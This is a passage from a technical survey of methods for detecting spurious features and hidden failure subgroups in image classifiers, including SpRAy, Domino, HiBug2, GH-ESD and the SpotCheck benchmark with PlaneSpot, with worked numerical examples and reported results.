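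This test is more thorough than the one for the horse tag because it covers the whole test set and changes the suspected feature in both directions. Its results also limit the finding, since the network recognised aeroplanes mostly from the aeroplanes themselves and used the strips as extra evidence.

### A thousand classes, and some missed features

PASCAL VOC has few enough classes for a person to compare their eigenvalues. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. They gave each class a score that is high when its clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them, and inspected the highest-scoring classes first. They found that a network used a watermark to recognise garbage trucks, a grey border with a watermark to recognise mountain bikes, and mannequins' heads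 to recognise stoles, a kind of shawl.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for suspicious features by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, the score predicted well which classes had such features. In the other two sets it was little better than guessing. Some of the lowest-scoring classes had suspicious features, so a low score doesn't rule them out. A high score doesn't prove a fault either. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and the third contained men's upper bodies. A person who knew what the class was supposed to mean had to decide which of these clusters was a fault.

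SpRAy also missed some features planted as a test. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured 20% of the training images of one digit. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images from the white ones for six of the ten networks. In some of the others, the colour had little effect, so there was little to find. But the network trained with coloured 8s often misread other coloured digits as 8, and its heatmaps did not show this.

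A simpler method, ranking pictures by how unusual the network's internal activations were, did worse on photographs. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another dataset, and the ranking picked out the patched aeroplanes about as well as chance. It worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "aeroplane". Activations are a kind of embedding, so clustering embeddings may also fail to find a spurious feature among correctly labelled images. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the network may have relied little on the patch when the picture also showed an aeroplane.

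### Removing the feature

Deleting the tagged photographs to fix the problem would also discard good images of horses. Anders and colleagues instead added the spurious feature to images of every class and continued training, so that the feature no longer indicated any one class. They also developed a method that cancels the feature inside the network without retraining.

The benefit of a repair is hard to measure on the ordinary test set, because a spurious feature helps the model there and a successful repair may lower its score. Anders and colleagues therefore also tested on images that all contained the feature. On the coloured digits, some of the original networks fell from about 99% accuracy to 10%, which means they assigned every digit to the same class. After the extra training, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

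Results on ImageNet were mixed when each repaired network was compared with one that had received the same extra training on unaltered images. For large Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, the repaired network did clearly better on the altered test set. For a jigsaw pattern that covered whole pictures, the repaired network recovered to about 50% accuracy, while the comparison network's accuracy collapsed. Repair helped slightly with the mannequin heads and made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark. None of the repairs visibly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

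A version that changed the network's internal activations seemed to work much better, but Anders and colleagues tested it by adding the same computed signal they had used in the repair. If that signal misrepresents the feature, a network can pass the test and still rely on the feature. This may have happened with ocarinas (small wind instruments), where heatmaps suggested that the network still used part of the coloured pattern it was supposed to ignore.

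### Would anyone notice a feature they did not expect?

An engineer who suspects a tag can look for it in the heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone with no such suspicion. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the feature, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class with the planted feature, they called the model spurious. They called a model normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every feature.

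They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ranges below cover four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, images with the feature, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the feature | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious against normal model, images without the feature | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
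| Spurious against normal model, images with the feature | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

In the first row, heatmaps can reveal a tag if the engineer picks an image that has one, but they hardly reveal a blur even then. In the second row, the engineer has only images without the feature, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give her no clear warning. For the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' heatmaps did differ noticeably, but that would be little use to an engineer who has no normal model to compare hers with.

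False alarms are a more serious problem for SpRAy. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the *normal* model's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for the tag, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, although that model did not rely on the tag. A high-contrast mark may produce a bright patch in a heatmap even if it does not affect the prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were told about possible spurious features. The median ratings of the spurious models were:

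| Explanation shown | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Among people who were not told, explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. Only the concept scores led people who *had* been told to reject the model. To use that method, someone must first think of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and then measure how strongly the prediction depends on it.

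*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective after all, and proposes a way to score any type of explanation by how well it reveals a spurious feature the user doesn't know about. A common measure would help because Adebayo and colleagues judged heatmaps by visual similarity and the other two types by a statistical test, so it's hard to tell which type did best.

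The objection applies only partly to SpRAy. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor clustered heatmaps, and their measure for unknown features leaves out every image that contains the feature, whereas SpRAy uses all the images of a class. In the horse case, a fifth of the images had the tag, and these formed their own groups without anyone picking them out. The engineer still has to recognise what the images in a group share, which may be hard for a feature like blur. Adebayo and colleagues also looked briefly at a method that cuts images into segments and clusters the segments. Its first step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

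Because of the false alarms, a cluster of heatmaps is best treated as a hypothesis about a failure, even when the tag is plainly visible in all of them. The check that Adebayo and colleagues used to classify their models would be a good way to test that hypothesis. It repeats the sports-car experiment on many images and gives the percentage of predictions that change when the feature is added, which a few edited photographs can't provide.

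## Chest X-rays and Domino: finding subgroups hidden inside a label

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found that a neural network for detecting collapsed lungs did much better on patients who already had a drain than on those who didn't. An untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening, so the network did worst on the patients a missed diagnosis would harm most.

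They call the underlying problem hidden stratification. One label, such as "pneumothorax", covers several different subgroups that nobody has recorded, and a good average hides a bad result on one of them. The network had learned from CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist marked which of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and the two groups came out very differently:

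| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Share detected if the network wrongly flags half of the other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The AUC is the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly measures performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem because the test set had the same unrecorded mix of treated and untreated patients as the training set.

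These figures don't prove that the network relied on the drain, because untreated collapsed lungs are often small and radiologists commonly miss them too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this difference in difficulty may exaggerate the gap. Adding a drain to X-rays of healthy lungs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues added the copyright tag to a picture of a car, would show more directly whether the network uses drains as evidence of a collapsed lung.

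Not every model has this weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial model in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and it was not meaningfully worse in any of the subgroups examined. Another option is to train without the shortcut. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out every image with a drain and still reached AUCs above 0.94, but those results don't measure how well the model works on patients with drains.

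### Three ways to find a subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test data. One model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but a radiologist's labels showed that it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone). These percentages imply that about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The method is slow, and it can't reveal a subgroup the experts didn't list.

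In error auditing, a person looks through the model's errors for anything unexpected. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The pattern stood out because only a fifth of all the collapsed lungs had no drain. Unlike the horse tag, it was visible in a list of errors. The auditor still has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

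The third way, algorithmic measurement, usually means clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the network's internal features for all the test images with a given label, using two to five clusters. Among clusters of more than 100 images, they compared those whose error rates differed widely. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. But on bone X-rays, the method failed to separate the subgroups they already knew of. Images with metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. Even the drain result is limited evidence, because the researchers already knew what to look for in the clusters.

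Subgroups will also differ somewhat by chance. To estimate how much, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a network on only the broad classes, and the worst subclass could score more than 30 percentage points below its class. When they shuffled the subclass names within each class, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance explains perhaps a third of the original variation. The same shuffle works for any set of groups defined by labels and takes almost no computation.

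Hazy Research (2020), a Stanford group, went further with a method that clusters each class into likely subclasses, then retrains the model to improve on the subclass where it performs worst. The method needs no subgroup labels, but the engineer may not learn what that subclass contains. The problem remains open in medicine. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information hospitals record, while most retraining methods assume somebody has already defined the groups.

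### Domino: grouping by resemblance and by error

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, addressed two weaknesses of plain clustering. K-means takes no account of the model's errors when it forms groups, and it leaves a person to work out what each group has in common. Domino works in three steps:

1. Embed: place every input in a space that images and text share.
2. Slice: fit a mixture model whose groups are similar in embedding, true label and prediction.
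3. Describe: find the phrase that lies closest to each group.

For ordinary photographs, the shared space comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. For these embeddings to capture a property, the reports have to mention it. If radiologists rarely noted a patient's drain, for example, the embeddings might not represent drains well.

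The second step extends the Gaussian mixture, with its bell-shaped clouds, to labels and predictions. Domino chooses the groups that maximise this log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i indexes the inputs and j the groups. The first factor, P(j), is the group's share of the data. The second measures how well the input's embedding, zᵢ, fits the group's cloud. The third is the share of the group that has the input's true label, yᵢ, and the fourth is the share that has its predicted label, ŷᵢ. The algorithm maximises ℓ by alternating between the same two steps as for an ordinary mixture.

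The weight γ (gamma) sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. With γ = 0, the formula is an ordinary Gaussian mixture that ignores errors. As γ grows, a group's members become more similar in their kind of error but may look less alike.

Suppose there are two groups of the same size, and 90% of the X-rays in each show a collapsed lung. In group A the model predicts "collapsed" for 90%, but in group B for only 20%, so B consists largely of missed cases. A new X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the model called healthy. Its embedding fits A five times as well as B. The two groups then get these scores:

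- A: 5 × 0.9^γ × 0.1^γ
- B: 1 × 0.9^γ × 0.8^γ

Dividing B's score by the sum of the two gives the probability that the X-ray belongs to B:

| γ | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 62% |

At γ = 10, the value in the *Domino* experiments, the errors favour B by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The embedding can still outweigh this, because Domino's embeddings usually have 128 numbers and the fits on all of them multiply together. If each number favoured A by a factor of just 1.18, together they would favour A by more than a billion. A suitable γ therefore depends on the embedding. *Domino* advises lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

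Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the true labels and the predictions differ most. For each class, it takes the absolute difference between the share of examples with that label and the share predicted to have it, then adds up the differences. Group A scores 0. In group B, 90% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung but the model predicts "collapsed" for only 20%, a difference of 0.7. The difference for "healthy" is also 0.7, so group B scores 1.4 and ranks first. A group with equally many false alarms and misses could score 0 however many errors it contained. To avoid such mixtures, Domino starts each group with examples of a single type, such as missed cases only. The members then share a type of error, but not necessarily a cause. A newer method, CB-SLICE, tries to group errors by cause.

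Domino uses the model's errors to help form its groups, so the error rate inside a group isn't a fair measure of a weakness. Held-out data doesn't solve this if Domino also assigns the new inputs to groups, because it will again tend to put the wrongly classified ones in the high-error groups. The engineer needs to define the group without referring to errors, and the third step supplies a candidate definition.

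### From a group to a phrase

To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its members, giving more weight to those that fit the group best. It then subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class and takes the dot product of the result with each candidate phrase's embedding. The phrase with the highest dot product becomes the description.

Subtracting the class average helps keep Domino from just repeating the label. Suppose that in a two-number embedding the group's average is (4, 3) and the average of all cars is (4, 1). The phrase "a photo of a car" is at (5, 0.5) and "a photo of a seat" is at (1, 3). Without the subtraction, "car" scores 4 × 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 21.5 and "seat" scores 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 13, so Domino would describe the group only as cars. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 2). Now "car" scores 1 and "seat" scores 6, which suggests that the group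 contains photos of car interiors.

Domino can only choose from the phrases it is given. For ImageNet photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made these phrases by putting each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For chest X-rays, they used about 160,000 passages from doctors' reports.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues apply the method to a standard image classifier used as a car detector. The classifier made 155 errors on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and several of these were cars that ImageNet had labelled as something else. Domino grouped 15 photographs, mostly of cars the model had missed or barely recognised, and its phrases for the group suggested pictures taken from inside a car. Other groups contained vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The photographs in one group seemed to have nothing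 in common.

These groups are plausible, but finding them can't show how many weaknesses Domino missed, because nobody knows the full list for an ordinary model.

### 1,235 models with known weaknesses

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained 1,235 models on data they had altered to produce a known weakness. In one example, they selected photographs of celebrities so that neckties and glasses usually appeared together (a correlation of 0.8). The resulting necktie detector was right about 99% of the time on people without a tie, but only about half the time when they wore glasses. Domino found this slice. The slice's ten highest-ranked members all wore glasses and no tie, and the phrases described them correctly.

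Of the models, 984 classified ordinary photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. A model counted only if its accuracy on the slice was more than 10 points below its accuracy on the rest. There were three kinds of slice. The last two columns show how often Domino ranked the slice's name, or a synonym, first or among its top ten phrases, for photographs only:

| Kind of slice | How it arose | Models | Named first | In the top ten |
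|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | The subgroup made up 1–10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | The label usually went with another property | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 1–30% of the subgroup's labels were wrong | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino identified 36% of the slices, a clear improvement of 12 percentage points over earlier methods. But it still missed most of them, and its first phrase was wrong in about three out of five cases. An engineer who runs Domino and finds nothing alarming therefore has little reason to be confident in the model. *Domino* warns of a false sense of security and recommends ordinary testing on representative data as well.

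Domino's advantage over earlier methods varies with the kind of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues gave several methods the same embeddings and measured precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked members that belong to the planted slice. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino scored 0.639, about twice the score of the next best method, George, which clusters each class separately. But on correlation slices, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that groups inputs by true label and prediction, so that all the missed cases form one group and all the false alarms another.

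The chest drain example suggests why. If a model relies on the drain, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be in patients without one, so a plain list of misses already contains the slice. More than half of the 1,235 models had this kind of weakness. For these models, the engineer may do just as well by reading the misses and the false alarms separately, as the radiologist did.

The benefit of a shared image–text space is also less certain than the summary of the results suggests. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that it beats image-only embeddings by at least 9 points. For photographs, that result comes from simulated models, whose errors outside the planted slice were random. With trained models, CLIP did no better than BiT, an image-only embedding. Both beat the classifier's own internal features by nearly 15 points, which is a practical reason not to cluster the classifier's features.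 The gap was much smaller on correlation slices. A model that relies on glasses to detect neckties has to represent glasses, so its own features can show them.

A trained model, unlike a simulated one, may also have real weaknesses that nobody planted. A method gets no credit for finding these, so 36% may understate what Domino can do. Other researchers have since tested Domino on weaknesses they planted themselves and with human users.

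### When the phrase is wrong

The phrase depends on a second model, which can make its own mistakes. Domino always returns the closest of its phrases, even if none fits, and people are unlikely to act on some of the results. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) repeats examples that Gao and colleagues collected for an earlier tool, AdaVision, including "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal".

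A sensible but wrong phrase is more dangerous than one that makes no sense. Suppose the detector fails on dark photographs, most of which show car interiors. "A photo of a car interior" would fit nearly every photograph in the group, but an engineer who relied on it would collect the wrong pictures. Even an exact description of a group can be wrong about the model, because the group may leave out all the interiors that the model recognised.

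The phrase is therefore only a failure hypothesis, which the engineer still has to test on new photographs chosen without looking at the model's predictions. She can separate the two explanations here by comparing bright interiors with dark ones. Domino's scores for naming slices don't replace this test, because they measure only how often the name matched a weakness that Eyuboglu and colleagues had planted.

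### HiBug2: describing every image before looking for errors

Later methods reverse the order by starting with descriptions and then measuring the errors on the inputs that fit them. Chen and colleagues call this "tag-then-slice". Their tool, HiBug2, uses GPT, a language model that can also process images, to list properties that might matter to the task, such as the object's colour, background clutter or image sharpness. It then assigns every image a value, or tag, for each property. A slice is any combination of tags, so its tags already describe it.

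The number of combinations grows very quickly, so HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time. It drops any combination with fewer than ten images, since adding another tag could only shrink the group. It also removes a slice if the model does better on it than on the broader slice it came from, because the extra tag then doesn't help explain the model's errors. For combinations of four properties, this search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

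In the main experiments, an error slice combined three properties and had a score at least 0.2 below the model's average. HiBug2 returned 1,086, 499 and 384 such slices for three image classifiers on five kinds of bear. One slice contained white teddy bears holding nothing, which the first classifier tended to confuse with polar bears. HiBug2 returned 11,357 slices for a model that locates people's limbs and joints.

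Many of these slices could be due to chance. If a model is right 78% of the time and its errors are random, a slice of ten images has about a 5% chance of containing five or more errors, enough to pass. Among 10,000 such slices, nearly 500 would pass even with no real weakness. Larger slices are much less likely to pass by chance, but HiBug2 uses the same cut-off for all sizes and doesn't test for significance. Shuffling the tags between images, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass names, would help estimate how many slices pass by chance.

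GPT also assigns some wrong tags. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average. That is reasonable for a slice of several hundred images, but in a slice of ten, two misplaced images can shift the accuracy by 20 points, which equals the cut-off.

Two other results are better evidence that HiBug2 finds real weaknesses. In the first, it proposed new slices, either by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one or by asking GPT for combinations likely to cause errors. Chen and colleagues measured the models' performance on these slices only afterwards, and it was lower for all three tasks. The drops ranged from 7.6% to 64.6% with replaced tags and from 18.0% to 27.2% with GPT's suggestions.

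In the second, they added training images that matched the worst slices and tested on separate data. With 500 extra images, accuracy on the bears rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data. For object detection, random images raised the score only from 0.651 to 0.655, while images chosen with HiBug2 raised it to 0.683.

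### GH-ESD: testing whether errors rise with the description

Some failures are hard to express as a list of tags. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify that a person is in front of the bicycle, and no simple tag captures a dumpster that looks like a truck. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore write each hypothesis as a full phrase. They test it on individual objects instead of whole images because an image-level score can hide a missed bicycle among a dozen correctly detected cars.

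GH-ESD gets some hypotheses from a language model, which generates conditions that usually make the task difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. It gets others by searching captions of the actual images for recurring properties. GH-ESD then uses a model that handles both images and text to check whether each object fits the hypothesis. It converts that model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1 by computing e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give 0.88.

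If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as this matching score rises. GH-ESD keeps objects that score above 0.5, sorts them and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window of at least five objects. It accepts the hypothesis if any of these lines has a slope above 0.2. In one set of examples, it accepted the hypothesis about dumpsters that resemble trucks, rejected the one about very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend, and could not decide on the one about cars largely hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

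This rule can accept a weakness that isn't real, because with many small windows the steepest line can easily slope upwards by chance. It can also reject a real weakness. If a detector misses 60% of distant cars whether their matching score is 0.6 or 0.95, the line is flat, even though 60% may be far worse than the detector's average. Simply comparing distant cars with the other objects would catch this case.

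Zhang and colleagues also tried a more conventional test, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between matching score and error, with a p-value below 0.05. They report that its results were stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings when testing many hypotheses. Without a correction, about five of every 100 false hypotheses would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The conventional test did about as well as the sliding window, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 compared with 0.77.

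To evaluate the method on object detection, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 images. Three senior researchers examined the errors of several models and defined 21 slices for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours, on this set and a similar one for outlining objects, deciding which errors belonged to which slice. The main results were:

| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
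| Precision-at-10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Slices proposed | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of proposed slices that matched a known one | 74% | 36% |
| Share of known slices found | 90% | 71% |

The shorter list may matter most in practice, because an engineer can read 102 hypotheses but not 3,666. The last two rows are less reliable than the first because a language model judged the matches, and the same model had helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

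Most of GH-ESD's success came from good hypotheses. Those based only on general knowledge of the task reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, those based only on the images reached 0.21, and those based on both reached 0.73. Testing for a trend, instead of applying a fixed error-rate cut-off, improved the F1 score by only 3.7% on average. GH-ESD may therefore do worse on an unusual weakness that a language model wouldn't think of, such as a copyright tag on horse photographs. But it did well on image sets in which researchers had deliberately tied objects to particular backgrounds. On one of these, NICO++, it scored 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino.

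Zhang and colleagues also used one accepted hypothesis, that the detector performs poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, to repair the detector. Further training on all bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images of partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. Part of that gain may come from emphasising difficult images of any kind. Giving the same extra weight to equally difficult bicycles that were not behind a person would test this.

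The benchmark is also easier than ordinary data because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined slices. This removed the scattered errors that real detectors make, so a method had many fewer chances to mistake a coincidence for a pattern.

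## SpotCheck: testing discovery methods on planted weaknesses

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SpotCheck, which tests slice discovery methods on models with known weaknesses. SpotCheck generates simple pictures of shapes and trains networks to fail on chosen kinds of picture. Researchers can then compare a method's output with the complete list of planted weaknesses.

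Nobody has a complete list of weaknesses for an ordinary model. Suppose a method examines a bird classifier and returns a group of parrots in cages, which no one has reported as a weakness before. The group could be a real weakness or a false alarm. An engineer can test this one group, but to know how many weaknesses the method missed, she would have to measure the model's accuracy on every subset that anyone could describe. Even in the *Domino* experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues knew only the one weakness they had planted in each model, so they couldn't count false alarms.

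The usual score, precision-at-10, does not count false alarms. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, computes it only for the returned group that best fits each known slice. A method that returned one good group and 19 meaningless ones would score as well as a method that returned only the good one. The share of known slices that a method finds is also hard to measure. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a method may split one slice into two groups or combine two slices in one group, so the result depends on what the researcher accepts as a match.

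### Pictures of shapes with wrong labels

The networks in SpotCheck classify pictures by whether they contain a square. The background is white or grey, and plain or speckled. A picture may also contain a rectangle, a circle or text, and each object can be normal or small, blue or orange, solid or striped. Each dataset varies six to eight of these properties and fixes the rest. Eight two-way choices allow at most 256 combinations, so the researchers know every property that distinguishes the pictures, apart from where the objects are.

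A planted weakness is a combination of five to seven properties, such as an orange, striped square on a speckled background with text somewhere in the picture. Plumb and colleagues gave every training picture with this combination the wrong label and labelled the others correctly. All the test pictures had correct labels.

The researchers generated 100 setups, each with its own dataset, one to three planted weaknesses and a network trained on that dataset. The networks were right on almost none of the pictures covered by the planted weaknesses and on about 99% of the rest, so they could have had few other weaknesses.

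### Scoring what a method returns

A method returns groups of test pictures. SpotCheck scores them in two steps:

1. A group G belongs to a planted weakness W if at least 80% of its pictures are in W, that is, |G ∩ W| / |G| ≥ 0.8.
2. The method has discovered W if the groups that belong to W together contain at least 80% of its pictures.

The discovery rate is the share of planted weaknesses that the method discovers. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that do not belong to any planted weakness.

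Suppose a network has two planted weaknesses, A and B, with 100 test pictures each, and a method returns three groups:

| Group | Pictures | From A | From B | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 34 | 17 | 17 | neither |
| 3 | 40 | 38 | 0 | A |

Groups 1 and 3 together contain 83 of A's pictures, so the method has discovered A but not B. Its discovery rate is 50% and its false discovery rate is 33%. Every picture in group 2 comes from a real weakness, but the group counts as false because a person would find it hard to say what the pictures share.

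The second step protects against descriptions that are too narrow. In one *Domino* example, the planted weakness was people wearing glasses, but the top pictures all showed men wearing glasses. Plumb and colleagues point out that an engineer might wrongly conclude that the model had a gender bias.

The false discovery rate is somewhat lenient. Plumb and colleagues calculate it only over the top-ranked groups that count towards the discovery rate, and they leave out setups in which a method discovers nothing, so a method that often discovers nothing can still have a low false discovery rate.

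### PlaneSpot: clustering on a flat map

Plumb and colleagues also developed their own method, PlaneSpot. They reasoned that clustering is usually easier with fewer numbers per input, whereas Domino, for example, clusters embeddings of 128 numbers. PlaneSpot examines one class at a time:

1. Take the classifier's own embedding of each image, from the last layer before its output.
2. Reduce each embedding to two numbers with scvis, a program that biologists first used to identify types of cell. It tries to keep similar inputs close together.
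3. Rescale both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Add a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight, w.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the three numbers. A standard formula, the Bayesian information criterion, sets the number of groups by rewarding a close fit and penalising extra groups.
5. Rank the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

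The third number helps separate failures from similar-looking successes. On 20 setups that Plumb and colleagues used only for tuning, PlaneSpot discovered 57% of the planted weaknesses with w = 0 and 95% with w = 0.025. Using fewer dimensions also helped. On another 50 setups, the discovery rate was 85% with two numbers from scvis and 53% with 16.

The ranking rule multiplies a group's error rate by its number of errors. A group of 60 inputs with 24 errors scores 0.4 × 24 = 9.6. A broader group of 300 inputs with 60 errors scores 0.2 × 60 = 12, so it ranks higher despite its lower error rate. A group of five inputs with two errors scores only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

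### How four methods did

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino and two other methods. Spotlight searches the classifier's embedding for compact regions where the model does badly. Barlow uses a decision tree, which divides images by one feature at a time. Each method received the test pictures that contained a square and could return up to ten groups. The table also gives results for two collections of photographs, COCO and OpenImages:

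| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | 39% |

On shapes, all four methods found a smaller share of the weaknesses in networks with two or three than in networks with one, and their false discovery rates rose. Tests with one weakness per model, like those in *Domino*, may therefore be too optimistic. An incomplete list can also do harm, because engineers who repair only the weakness they know about may make the model worse elsewhere. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this often happened.

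Every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding weaknesses defined by more properties. These weaknesses are also rarer, because each extra property roughly halves the number of matching pictures. All four methods had more trouble when a weakness depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

A method's settings also affected which weaknesses it found. Two settings of Spotlight had the same discovery rate on the tuning setups, 88%, but one was better at finding broad weaknesses and the other at finding specific ones. Plumb and colleagues could tune each method because they knew which weaknesses they had planted, but an engineer with a real model doesn't know its weaknesses in advance and may have to try several settings.

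Many failures came from merging different weaknesses into one group. When PlaneSpot missed a planted weakness, on average 57% of that weakness's pictures were in merged groups, like group 2 in the example. For the other methods, the figure was 33% to 39%. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten setups where it merged weaknesses most. In eight of the maps, they could easily see the weaknesses as separate areas, so the embedding had kept the weaknesses apart and the clustering had joined them. An engineer who looks at the map as well as the finished groups might notice the merging.

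### From shapes to photographs

For the COCO test, Plumb and colleagues trained networks to recognise animals, vehicles or furniture in photographs of everyday scenes. They planted weaknesses on broad groups of images, such as those showing zebras, and on more specific ones, such as those showing elephants with people. Training with wrong labels produced weaknesses less reliably here, and the network learned every intended weakness in only 65 of 90 setups. A weakness counted as learned if the network's recognition rate was at least 20 percentage points lower on the planted images than on the others.

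As a result, networks with three weaknesses had learned proportionally fewer specific ones than networks with one (40% compared with 54%), so the number of weaknesses and their specificity no longer varied independently. Plumb and colleagues therefore made new sets of networks in which only one of the two varied. The methods still generally did worse when there were more weaknesses and when the weaknesses were more specific.

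The methods did much worse on COCO than on shapes, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. The best method still missed about half of the planted weaknesses. The false discovery rate can't be calculated for photographs, because the networks could have other, unlisted weaknesses.

On OpenImages, the planted weaknesses were kinds of bird and the second threshold was only 30%, so the higher rates in the last column don't mean the task was easier.

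Domino overtook Spotlight on COCO, partly because of its CLIP embedding, which may represent photographs better than drawn shapes. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own embedding instead, its discovery rate on shapes rose from 64% to 80%. Engineers should therefore test embeddings on the kind of data they have.

### When a group contains only the errors

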